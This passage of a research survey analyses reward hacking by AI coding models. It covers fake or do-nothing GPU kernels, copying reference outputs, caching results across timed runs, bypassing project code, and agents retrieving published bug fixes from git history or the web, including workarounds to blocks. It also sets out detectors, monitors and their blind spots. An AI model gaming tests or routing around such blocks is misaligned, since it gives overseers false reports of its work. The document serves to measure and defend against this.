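A far more capable starting model did not remove the problem. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026), a team at the company Makora trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming. The reward for a correct program was

R = 1 / (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8))

The baseline for speedup was PyTorch's compiler, which combines operations automatically. A correct program earned a reward of about 0.31 even if it was extremely slow, 0.55 if it matched the compiler and 0.77 if it ran twice as fast. So a fake that matched the compiler could earn more than half the maximum.

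Tehrani and colleagues identified six kinds of fake. Their first defence was a static check, which analyses the code without running it. The check starts at the program's entry point, follows every name the code uses, and gives a reward of 0 if it never reaches a custom kernel. The last column below shows the check's result for the simplest form of each fake.

| Fake | What the program does | Does a custom kernel run? | Does the static check catch it? |
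|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the standard PyTorch operation | No | Yes |
| Identity kernel | Calls PyTorch, then copies the result with a custom kernel | Yes | No |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zero or multiply by one | Yes | No |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and discards its result | Yes | No |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs | No | No |
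| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never calls it | No | Yes |

Ghost optimisation passes because the code mentions the kernel, even though the condition for using it is never met. To catch the fakes that pass, the team used a judge model, again GPT-5, with a prompt that described the known fakes and provided a label for new ones. They report no rate for any of the six fakes and no error rate for the judge. Training raised the share of correct programs on 264 test problems from 43.7 to 77.0 percent, but the share that beat the compiler rose only from 14.8 to 21.8 percent. The team attributes the difference partly to a reward that did not strongly favour speed.

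If test inputs are badly chosen, a program can pass by returning its input unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a ReLU task whose inputs were never negative, so ReLU had no effect on them. GPT-5.5, a finished model under test, wrote a program that returned the input untouched when it had a particular shape and ran a real kernel otherwise. The reported speedup was 374x. *KernelBench-Verified* calls this deliberate, because the real kernel would pass a check that used other shapes. The code does distinguish between shapes, but the model's purpose is an inference.

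### Checking who did the calculation

Running a program shows whether it uses a custom kernel at all. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment that records every Triton kernel a program launches and marks the program as incorrect if it launches none. This check catches both ghost optimisation and forgotten kernels, but an identity kernel still passes because it runs.

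An 8-billion-parameter model trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained with it kept improving. During training, the share of the larger model's programs for KernelBench's operation sequences that failed the check fell from about 20 percent to about 3 percent. These figures come from benchmark tests at different stages of training and do not measure cheating on the training tasks themselves.

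*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used stricter checks in several layers. Its verifier first looks for the marker that declares a Triton kernel. A rule-based program then checks that the code calls the kernel and does not rely on PyTorch modules for the main calculation. A judge model looks for what these rules miss, such as kernels that only copy data or omit a required step. Finally, the harness compiles the program and tests its correctness and speed, much as KernelBench does. Code that fails at any layer receives zero reward.

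The team also ran this verifier on existing models. Another group had trained one of these, the 8-billion-parameter AutoTriton, on examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct output and the presence of the Triton marker. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which at least one of ten attempts counted as correct, with and without the checks on which code did the calculation.

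| Model | Single operations, unchecked | Single operations, checked | Sequences, unchecked | Sequences, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no kernel training | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no kernel training | 74 | 69 | 79 | 14 |
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| TritonRL, first trained on DeepSeek-R1's examples | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |

AutoTriton's apparent success on sequences almost disappears. Its training seems to have encouraged invalid programs. Its starting model produced at least one valid program in ten attempts on 49 percent of sequence tasks, while AutoTriton did so on 11 percent. But the reward may not be the only cause, because KernelLLM, a model that learned only from examples, also produced more invalid programs after training than before. Its training data, KernelBook, includes code that performs a convolution in PyTorch and uses Triton only to add a constant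 to each channel of the output. A model can learn such a shortcut by imitation, before any reward is involved.

Removing the checks for shortcuts raises the score of Woo and colleagues' model by at most 3 points on single operations, but from 23 to 77 percent on sequences of operations. Their claim that the model gains little from shortcuts therefore holds only for single operations. On sequences, it still leaves much of the harder work to PyTorch.

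### Do harder tasks cause more copying?

The same tests give some evidence that models copy more when tasks are harder. DeepSeek-R1's first attempts were valid Triton programs on 83 percent of single operations and 7 percent of sequences. For TritonRL, the figures were 88 and 28 percent. But a sequence contains several operations, and leaving even one important calculation to PyTorch can make the whole program invalid, so validity would probably fall on longer tasks even if each operation were equally easy.

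An experiment that varied the training tasks comes closer to testing the effect of difficulty. Woo and colleagues trained copies of one model on single operations, on sequences of operations, or on an equal mixture of the two, then tested each copy on sequences. The starting model produced at least one valid program in ten attempts on 55 percent of the test tasks. Training on single operations or on the mixture raised this to 63 percent, while training on sequences alone lowered it to 50 percent. Woo and colleagues suggest that successes on the harder tasks were too rare to teach the model much.

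That result agrees with half of the explanation in *Kevin*, that a model learns little honest work from tasks it nearly always fails. It does not test the other half, that copying becomes dominant when it is rewarded, because the verifier gave no reward for copies. The differences are also small, so confirming them would require repeated runs. A direct test would train the same model on easy and hard tasks, with copying still rewarded, and count the copies in each run.

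### Lazy optimisation

A model can also write a real kernel that does useful work but barely speeds up the program. Liu and colleagues use the term "lazy optimisation" for cases where the model speeds up an easy operation and leaves the time-consuming ones alone. In one of their examples, the model replaced a simple summation with its own kernel. The paper reports that kernel's share of the program's GPU time inconsistently, as 0.014 percent and as a ratio of 0.0014, which is 0.14 percent.

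If an operation takes a fraction p of the reference's run time and the new kernel performs it s times as fast, the speedup of the whole program is

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a convolution takes 95 percent of the run time and a ReLU takes the other 5 percent. Reducing the ReLU's run time to zero would give a speedup of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. For an overall speedup of 1.2, the rewritten operations must account for at least a sixth of the original run time, even if the new kernel takes no time. If the new kernel is twice as fast as the old one, they must account for at least a third.

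KernelBench's Fast@1 is the share of programs that are correct and at least as fast as the reference. Fast@1.2 requires them to be at least 1.2 times as fast. A program that improves only the ReLU counts towards Fast@1 but can never count towards Fast@1.2. During training, Liu and colleagues saw Fast@1 rise steadily while Fast@1.2 levelled off after about 100 steps. They first suspected unstable training. Correcting a mismatch between the software that generated attempts and the software that updated the model made training steadier, but it did not raise the level at which Fast@1.2 stalled.

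They then changed the reward. The original gave a correct program 1 point plus its speedup, capped at 3. The new version added the profiling ratio, which is the fraction of the program's GPU time spent in kernels the model wrote:

R = 1 + speedup + (time in the model's kernels / total GPU time)

In the example above, the lazy program earns about 2.05 under either version. A program that performs both operations in its own kernels and matches the reference's speed now earns 3 instead of 2.

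Liu and colleagues argue that speed still dominates, so the model has no incentive to write slow kernels to increase its share of the run time. This is right for a given choice of operations, because making the kernel faster always raises the total until the cap is reached. But the choice of operations can change the result. A complete rewrite at half the reference's speed earns 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, more than the lazy program, although anyone using the software would prefer the lazy one. This may be useful during training because it rewards practice on the time-consuming operation, but only if the model can implement that operation fairly reliably. At half speed, the complete rewrite would have to be correct in more than about 82 percent of attempts to earn more on average than a lazy program that always worked.

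The team therefore also filtered the attempts used for training. They discarded programs with a profiling ratio below 0.3, kept all those above 0.4 and kept a rising share of those in between. This removes programs with half-done optimisation, but it can also remove excellent ones. If a model takes an operation that used half the run time and makes it ten times faster, the whole program runs 1.8 times as fast. But the new kernel then takes up only 9 percent of the program's run time, so the filter would discard the program.

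The new reward and the filter together raised Fast@1.2 substantially. The table gives results on sequences of operations, first against ordinary PyTorch and then against the same program optimised by PyTorch's compiler.

| Model | Fast@1 | Fast@1.2 | Fast@1 against compiler | Fast@1.2 against compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 30.6% | 9.2% | not reported | not reported |
| 8B model before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 5.6% | not reported | not reported |
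| Dr. Kernel, 8B | 46.0% | 20.0% | 20.6% | 0.8% |
| Dr. Kernel, 14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 22.1% | 3.6% |

A gap between the first two measures remains for every model, including GPT-5, which did not go through this training. Some of the gap must come from legitimate kernels with modest speedups, so it does not by itself measure half-done optimisation. All the models score lower when compared with the compiler. Fewer than 2 percent of the 14B model's programs beat the compiler by a fifth or more, which suggests that a programmer could already get most of the model's larger speedups from this standard tool.

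### When calling a library is good engineering

Many of these programs left a convolution to PyTorch, which often passes it to cuDNN, Nvidia's library of tuned operations. Liu and colleagues saw their model try to write convolutions in Triton during training, but small models with little training data could not match cuDNN. In one of their best examples, the model kept the library's convolution and combined most of the other operations in its own kernels, and those kernels took 86 percent of the GPU time. An engineer asked to speed up the network might well do the same.

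The projects differ in how they treat such a program. *Kevin*'s final check would give it zero, and *TritonRL*'s judge is instructed to call it cheating. The judge's rules also require a kernel to address a known bottleneck, which rules out some lazy optimisation. Liu and colleagues accept the program as long as one Triton kernel runs, and reward it according to its speed and profiling ratio. The choice of definition can greatly change a result. Liu and colleagues counted 30.6 percent of AutoTriton's programs for sequences as correct and at least as fast as the reference. Under Woo and colleagues' verifier, AutoTriton solved 1 percent of the same kind of task, even with ten attempts at each.

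Whether the library call is a shortcut depends on what the developer asked for. Kevin's prompt told the model to replace PyTorch's operators with CUDA kernels and prohibited most of PyTorch's neural network module, so a copied convolution clearly broke the rules. Woo and colleagues' training prompt asked for custom kernels to replace "as many PyTorch operators as possible" to maximise speedup. A model that kept a fast convolution because its own would be slower arguably followed that instruction, but the judge would still reject its program.

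A developer who wants the fastest program should allow libraries and measure speedup against the best existing version, including the compiler's. Copying the reference then brings no improvement, and calling a library is an ordinary design choice. A developer who wants the model to learn to write convolutions, perhaps for a new chip with no tuned library, should prohibit the library in the prompt, enforce the ban in the verifier and accept slower programs at first. The task statement should also specify the permitted inputs. If it guarantees non-negative inputs to a ReLU, skipping the ReLU is a legitimate optimisation.

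## General-purpose models asked to make programs faster

Users also ask trained, general-purpose models to speed up ordinary software, and testers have found these models taking many of the same shortcuts. The tests do not train the models, and developers have published little about the rewards they used in training. A model's behaviour in a test cannot show whether it learned to cheat from rewards for speed, rewards for passing tests or examples in its training data. Rogero cites Thaman's benchmark as linking reinforcement learning to higher rates of reward hacking, but this association does not identify the reward responsible.

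### METR's fine-tuning task

METR drew attention to the problem in June 2025 with *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Some of the evidence came from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, the model being tested must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) without changing the result. The score is the logarithm of the running time in seconds, so lower is better. The scoring program checks the result by comparing the weights the script produces with those from the original script. The differences must add up to less than 5.3.

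A script can meet these conditions by copying the reference weights to the output folder. If the original takes 300 seconds, it scores 5.7, and an engineer who halves the time gets 5.0. A script that only copies a file might take 3 seconds and get 1.1. To match that, the engineer would have to halve the original time between six and seven times. The copy also does better on the correctness check because it matches the reference exactly, whereas honest optimisations often change how the computer rounds numbers and so produce slightly different weights.

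METR looked for cheating by examining unusually high scores and by having a language model read the records of the runs. METR found that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, cheated in nearly every run of this task. A stricter harness could train on new data at scoring time and calculate the reference weights afterwards, leaving nothing to copy, but it would then have to run the slow original script for every submission.

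METR also tested whether a different prompt would help. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between prompts may be due to chance. All five figures are multiples of 5 percent, which is consistent with 20 runs per prompt. In that case, 80 and 95 percent would be 16 and 19 runs, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. The widest gap, between 70 and 95 percent, would occur by chance about one time in eleven, and it is the most extreme of ten possible comparisons. Reliably detecting a real difference between 80 and 95 percent would take about 75 runs per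 prompt, and detecting one between 70 and 80 percent would take nearly 300. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that asking for intended methods makes cheating worse.

It is much better evidence that none of the instructions solved the problem. If a model cheats in 14 runs out of 20, its true rate is very probably above 45 percent. The instructions may have failed because models do not classify the shortcut as cheating. According to Rogero, 72 percent of the reward hacking episodes in Thaman's benchmark included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought, and Thaman suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. But this explanation does not fit the second prompt well, because copying a finished result is plainly not what the designer of a speed task intended.

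### GSO and its HackDetector

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks, many more than RE-Bench, drawn from the histories of 10 software projects by searching for changes that made the code faster. Each task gives an agent the code from before one of these changes and a test script to speed up. An attempt succeeds if the program still works correctly and reaches at least 95 percent of the human expert's speedup. If the expert made the program 2.4 times as fast, the agent has to make it about 2.3 times as fast. GSO measures the speedup on hidden tests that use the code in different ways.

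The prompt, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, tells the model to keep the code functionally equivalent and not to over-optimise for the inputs in the test script. Models often over-optimised for those inputs anyway. In November 2025, Shetty and Jain (2025) introduced HackDetector, a judge model that looks for gaming in patches (proposed changes to the code). For each patch, they assemble a case file with the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric that distinguishes real improvement from gaming. GPT-5 reads the file several times independently, giving a verdict with reasons each time, and the majority verdict is final.

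On average, HackDetector flagged 30 percent of attempts as reward hacks. The correctness tests rejected some of these, but 18 percent of all attempts were reward hacks that passed the tests. For o3, it was as high as 30 percent. Most of the gamed patches were not fast enough to count as successes, and at GSO's 95 percent threshold only 1 to 5 percent of attempts were both successful and gamed. For a model that seldom succeeds, that can still be a large share of its successes. If a model appears to succeed on 10 percent of tasks but gamed 5 percent, half of its apparent successes are false. After Shetty and Jain removed the gamed patches, o3 fell from second to sixth place on the leaderboard and Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from fifth to tenth.

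One of o3's patches bypassed the code it was supposed to speed up in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The patch added a file that Python runs automatically at startup. This file hid the project's copy of NumPy, loaded another copy already installed on the machine and replaced one of that copy's functions with a faster version. The tests then timed the installed copy instead of the project's.

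A patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 was faster because it checked less of its input. The task was to select rows from a dataset by row number. If the numbers are consecutive, the program can take the rows as one block, which is about 100 times faster than collecting them one by one. The expert's patch compared every number in the list with a counter, but Claude's checked only the first, middle and last. In the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, those three numbers match a consecutive list, so the program returns row 3 instead of row 7. GSO's random test lists almost never have this pattern. The patch is wrong, but the code alone does not show whether the model exploited the tests or made a careless assumption.

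GPT-5's patch for NumPy's exponential function is a more debatable case. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so the patch calculated the exponential of each in advance and looked up the results. Shetty and Jain call this gaming because it speeds up only the format and default settings that some tests use, and replaces a standard function with a cruder one. The expert instead added fast 16-bit routines inside the library. But lookup tables are an ordinary engineering technique, and this one works for any 16-bit input, including those not in the tests.

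Cases like this make the judge's accuracy important. Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand. That can reveal false alarms but not gamed patches the detector missed, and they report no error rate for either. Majority voting helps less than it would if the verdicts' errors were independent, because all the verdicts come from one model reading the same file, and it will probably repeat many of its mistakes. With independent errors, a majority of five verdicts that were each right 80 percent of the time would be right 94 percent of the time.

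### How timing feedback encourages stored results

In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied HackDetector's method to other agents. They combined it with a check from SWE-fficiency, a similar benchmark, for programs that run different code depending on whether they detect that the harness is timing or testing them, and they reviewed every flagged patch by hand. The counts below are calculated from their percentages. A "match" is a correct patch that reached 95 percent of the expert's speedup.

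| Model and agent software | GSO matches (102 tasks) | Flagged as gaming | SWE-fficiency-Lite matches (100 tasks) | Flagged as gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, OpenHands | 10 | 6 | 26 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2, PerfAgent | 11 | 5 | 46 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenHands | 21 | 1 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1, Codex | 19 | 1 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, PerfAgent | 45 | 5 | 75 | 1 |

Kimi-K2 had a larger share of its matches flagged than GPT-5.1 in every comparison, although the GSO counts are small and Deng and colleagues used a different version of Kimi-K2 on each benchmark.

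PerfAgent is the team's own system. It measures each patch, tells the agent the result and where the program spends its time, and asks for further improvement up to five times. It then keeps the fastest correct patch. As in Sakana AI's evolutionary search, a patch with a false timing can be selected without any training.

Deng and colleagues saw this happen when they tested a simpler version in which GPT-5.1 received only timings. The test script on SWE-fficiency-Lite ran the same work many times and averaged the results, so a program could appear faster by storing its first result and reusing it, as some of CUDA-L1's programs did. If a 1-second operation runs 100 times and each repeat takes 0.001 seconds, the average is 0.011 seconds, an apparent speedup of about 91 times. If the script times only the first run, it shows no speedup.

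With averaged timings, GPT-5.1 appeared to match the expert on 62 of 100 tasks, but the detector flagged 18 of those patches. Fourteen of them stored results or other information between runs. The team then ran the agent again with a script that timed only the first run. This time the agent matched the expert on 49 tasks, and the detector flagged 3 patches.

Subtracting the flagged patches leaves 44 honest successes with averaged timings and 46 with first-run timings. Removing the loophole therefore cut the false successes but barely raised the number of honest ones, which suggests that the model took most of the shortcuts on tasks where it could not have found a real optimisation within its budget. The evidence is limited because these are totals from single runs, and the model may have solved different tasks in each.

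### GSO scores in 2026

GSO scores have since risen substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25 percent, according to GSO's winter 2025 update. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, which takes its results from the benchmark's official records, now lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1 percent, GPT-5.5 at 40.2 percent and o3 at 12.5 percent. These scores include no deduction for gaming. If gaming still affected only 1 to 5 percent of attempts, it would explain little of the rise.

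The machine used for testing can also change a score. Deng and colleagues obtained 20.6 percent for GPT-5.1 by testing GSO's published OpenHands patches on an Amazon server, while the AIMS Lab recorded 15.1 percent. The two results may not cover exactly the same attempts, but the 5.5-point gap is several times larger than the one-point deduction for gaming.

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this instability by running the experts' own patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. For GSO, 91 of the 102 patches beat the original code every time, but only 39 always met the benchmark's own minimum speedup, usually 1.2x. On SWE-Perf, another benchmark of this kind, 11 of 140 did. The median reduction in running time on SWE-Perf was just 0.03 percent, so an agent that did nothing would nearly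 match many of the experts.

Across GSO and SWE-fficiency, 450 tasks gave stable results. Chen and colleagues found that on 384 of them, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the expert. This is an optimistic measure of ability because it takes the best of ten submissions.

### Shortcuts by 2026 models

Models from 2026 still take shortcuts on speed tasks. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 deliberately slow C programs to speed up. It tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in seven pairings of model and agent software. Some of the first results were implausibly good. One shortcut produced a measured speedup of 493 times, while the best result that survived checking was about 23 times.

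An automated screen flagged suspicious results, and a performance expert then examined the code and trajectories. This audit found seven shortcut cases, six by GPT-5.5 and one by Kimi-K2.6. It found nothing comparable in the trajectories examined from GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. The audit did not cover every run, so these counts cannot be used to calculate a cheating rate for each model.

In a typical case, the agent left the test program unchanged but studied how it worked and rewrote the code to suit it. Cui and colleagues later added rules that indicate what this can involve. One requires a dictionary, which stores values under keys, to return values that the program actually inserted. If a test only stores values that can be calculated from their keys with a simple formula, a program can pass by storing nothing and calculating each value when the test looks it up. The same program would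 fail with values that don't follow the formula.

The team obtained valid results in six of the seven cases by rerunning the task under stricter rules, and discarded the seventh. On a task that involved solving large systems of equations, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 had independently used the same shortcut, producing the expected answers without doing the calculation. When rerun, GPT-5.5 legitimately made the program 13.1 times as fast, while Kimi-K2.6 achieved no speedup. GPT-5.5 had evidently skipped work it could do, whereas Kimi-K2.6 may have been unable to do it, though one run is not enough to tell. On a text-processing task, GPT-5.5 also achieved valid speedups of 10.3 and 11.9 times after the team prohibited its shortcuts.

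The stricter rules were much more specific than METR's prompts. They prohibited the agent from analysing or replacing the test program, hard-coding its expected results or intercepting its timing functions. They also warned that the final evaluation might use a different test program and random checks of whether the code still behaved correctly. Because Cui and colleagues tightened the instructions and the checks at the same time, their results do not show which change made the difference.

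Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that the boundary is hard to draw. Engineers routinely study how people use a program and tune it for that use, and specialising for a workload that a company runs every day can be good engineering. To measure general skill, the researchers required an optimisation to keep a similar benefit when they replaced the test data with equivalent data.

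## Coding agents that look up the published fix

Developers also train coding agents to repair faulty software, and reward them for passing tests rather than for speed. Many of these tasks come from real bugs whose fixes are already public. An agent that finds the published fix can copy it and pass the tests without working out what was wrong.

### How a fixed bug becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each project has a repository containing its files and a history of saved changes, called commits. Users report bugs as issues. Programmers propose fixes as pull requests, and the project's maintainers merge the ones they accept.

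Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of each pull request, and kept only those where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its patch passes the tests for the issue and does not break anything the other tests cover.

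Several later benchmarks follow the same approach. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 in several programming languages, and SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks that tend to take longer.

This method supplies a reference solution and a verifier for every task, but the reference solution is public. Git, which manages a repository's history, can restore the files to an old commit while keeping all the later commits. An agent can search those commits for a word from the issue and display the fix. Even if someone has deleted the history, the fix is still on GitHub and usually in later releases of the software.

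*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The agent searched the local commit history once for the issue number and found the commit with the fix. The paper points out that web search and the local history lead to the same answer, so a harness has to block both.

### Poolside's weekend jump

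Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a training run at their company, Poolside, which develops coding models. Its Laguna M.1 model gained 20 percent on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend, reaching about 64 percent. That score would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team suspected reward hacking because other benchmarks showed no such jump.

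The team easily traced the immediate cause to later commits left in the task environments, which the agent was searching. In one task from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, the agent searched every branch for the name of a function, found a promising later commit and displayed all its changes. The team deleted the history outside the current branch. It also found the flaw in other benchmarks and proposed corrections to SWE-Bench Pro, to a similar benchmark called Multi-SWE-bench, and to the code that runs both in a harness called Harbor.

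After this fix, the team found agents trying to download projects from GitHub and search their history. Poolside tried blocking GitHub's address. This worked well for the SWE-bench family, but the harness needed GitHub to install software, and agents had legitimate reasons to read other projects' source code. Even with GitHub blocked, agents searched web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, which distribute finished software. One agent tried to download another release of Astropy, an astronomy library, to copy a function from it. Some of these attempts failed, but the team still considered the tendency a problem.

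The score jumped during training, but it was measured on a benchmark. Adams and colleagues do not report whether the training tasks had the same flaw. If the training tasks did, training would have rewarded the searches directly. Otherwise, the model may have become better at exploring repositories in general and then found the fixes during the test.

### Training with and without a block on lookups

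The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares reinforcement learning with and without a block on lookups. In both runs, the team had already removed later commits and the repository's link to GitHub. Without the block, the agent still learned to retrieve fixes as it became more capable. It restored the link to GitHub, downloaded the repository again or fetched pages with command-line tools.

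The block rejects any command that contains both a link to a repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and tells the agent that the action is prohibited. The team did not want to cut off the network completely because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. With the block, the average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130 during training, which the team describes as an emerging ability to work on long tasks. After reading trajectories, the team concluded that the block had effectively eliminated reward hacking, but it does not report how often agents looked up fixes in either run. A rule like this would miss a command that downloads a later release from a package registry, because that command need not contain a repository link.

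The block also did not teach the model to avoid lookups when they are available. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tested the released Qwen3-Coder-Next on SWE-Bench Pro with no internet access. It scored 57.8 percent in the published environments, which contain later commits, and 43.4 percent after the team removed those commits. In Qwen's own tests, also without the later commits, it scored 42.7 and 38.7 percent with two harnesses.

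This may be because Qwen rewarded whole trajectories according to whether the agent completed the task. An agent that tried a lookup, was blocked and then fixed the bug honestly still earned the reward, so training could reinforce the attempted lookup along with the rest of the trajectory. But the released model also learned from other models and from recorded trajectories, so the habit may have come from somewhere else.

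In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team penalised looking up the published fix. A monitor checked each trajectory for signs such as opening the original pull request or searching for the commit with the fix, and training reduced the reward for the tokens involved. The team regularly reviewed new trajectories and added any other lookup methods it found to the monitor's list.

The table compares a model trained without the monitor and one trained with it. All figures are percentages of attempts.

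| Benchmark | No monitor: passed, not flagged | No monitor: passed, flagged | With monitor: passed, not flagged | With monitor: passed, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5 | 41.4 | 65.0 | 0.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7 | 23.8 | 66.3 | 0.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4 | 20.6 | 50.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 40.2 | 28.6 | 60.5 | 0.6 |

Training with the monitor lowered the total pass rate from 68.8 to 61.1 percent on average, so someone looking only at the score would have preferred the model trained without it. But that model's unflagged successes dropped sharply late in training, while its total could keep rising. One weakness is that the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so a model that learned to look up fixes in ways the monitor missed would also appear to have improved.

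In training data from the same project, lookups still earned rewards after the team had cleaned the repositories. Only 4.3 percent of attempts retrieved a solution file or similar material, but 72 percent of those passed, compared with 60 percent of all attempts. The 21 percent of attempts that searched the repository's history passed slightly less often than average. These figures are correlations, and they probably understate how much a successful lookup helps, because agents may search more when they are stuck.

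### Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8

Testing a finished model with lookups blocked better shows whether it needed them. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain, reports such a test by Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. Jain and his colleagues collected 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 Max, Anthropic's model at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. A judge model, which was not told whether the attempt had passed, read each task and trajectory and decided whether the agent had retrieved the known answer.

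According to the judge, 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. In 57 percent of all attempts, successful or not, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9 percent it took the fix from the local history. One agent found a page with both the reference solution and the hidden tests, and another obtained the hidden tests and wrote in the exact error message needed to pass them.

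Sometimes the environment suggested that a fix existed. In a task from SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The installed copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not occur. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and began searching for the fix.

Cursor then tested the models in a stricter harness. The harness replaced each repository's history with a single commit and restored the original history only for scoring. It also blocked network access except to approved package registries.

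| Model and benchmark | Lookups available | Lookups closed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort), SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
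| Opus 4.6 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had a large drop on SWE-Bench Pro, so Jain does not treat its standard score as a reliable measure of its ability.

### How many lookups replaced work the model could do?

With lookups available, Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1 percent of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and 63 percent of those passes used a retrieved fix. Retrieved fixes therefore accounted for about 55 points of the score (0.63 × 87.1). Blocking lookups lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model apparently could have earned the other 41 points, about three quarters of the 55, by doing the work itself.

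This estimate assumes that the judge was right, that the audited attempts were the ones used to calculate the 87.1 percent, and that the whole drop came from tasks where the model had retrieved the fix. Jain reports no error rate for the judge. The table shows how the estimate changes if some of these assumptions are wrong.

| Assumption | Retrieved fixes that replaced work the model could do |
|---|---|
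| As above | 74% |
| Only 50% of successes really used a retrieved fix | 68% |
| 4 of the 14 points came from honest work that needed the web | 82% |
| The model passed a third of the tasks it had failed before | 66% |
| The model passed all the tasks it had failed before | 51% |

The last two rows allow for chance differences between runs. If the model passed some tasks in the strict harness that it had failed before, it must have lost more than 14 points on the others. Even in the most extreme case, the share is still about half, as long as the judge was right.

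The strict harness may also have left some sources of answers open. An agent could still download a later release from a package registry, as Poolside's agent tried to do with Astropy, or recall a fix from its training data. Either would count here as the model's own work, so the true share of honest ability may be lower.

*The Verification Horizon* offers a rough comparison. With the monitor, flagged successes fell by 28.0 points on average and unflagged successes rose by 20.3, or 73 percent as much. This may agree with Cursor's figure partly by coincidence, because the Qwen team compared two differently trained models, and the monitored one had probably practiced honest repairs more.

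The estimate also suggests that Opus 4.8 did not limit lookups to tasks it could not solve. If a model looked up fixes on randomly chosen tasks and always succeeded, the share of those tasks it could have solved unaided would equal its score without lookups. For Opus 4.8 that score is 73 percent, close to the estimated 74 percent. If only the score matters and searching is quick and nearly always works, searching is a reasonable first step on any task.

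Weaker models seem to depend more on the fixes they find. Gupta and colleagues attribute 18.1 points of Qwen3-Coder-Next's score in the published environments to leaked history, and removing the history lowered the score by 14.4 points. By the same calculation, only about a fifth of those lookups replaced work the model could do. Given the sampling error in the two scores, the share could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

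The drop in a model's score does not measure how often it looks up answers. A capable model can copy most of its fixes and still lose little when it has to work unaided, so Opus 4.6 could have looked up many fixes despite its tiny drop. Likewise, Composer's larger drop on SWE-Bench Pro may mean that it needed the fixes more than Opus 4.8 did, not that it looked them up more often. Jain concludes from the drops that reward hacking is much more common in newer models, but comparing rates would require auditing every model's trajectories.

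Other tests cast doubt on a simple trend by model generation. Gupta and colleagues compared 17 models on SWE-Bench Pro, turning the internet off and changing only the local history. They also counted how often a successful agent had displayed the exact commit containing the fix. This count is a lower bound because agents can find the same changes in other ways.

| Model | With later history | Without it | Drop in points | Passed after displaying the fix |
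|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | 4.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 | 4.3% |
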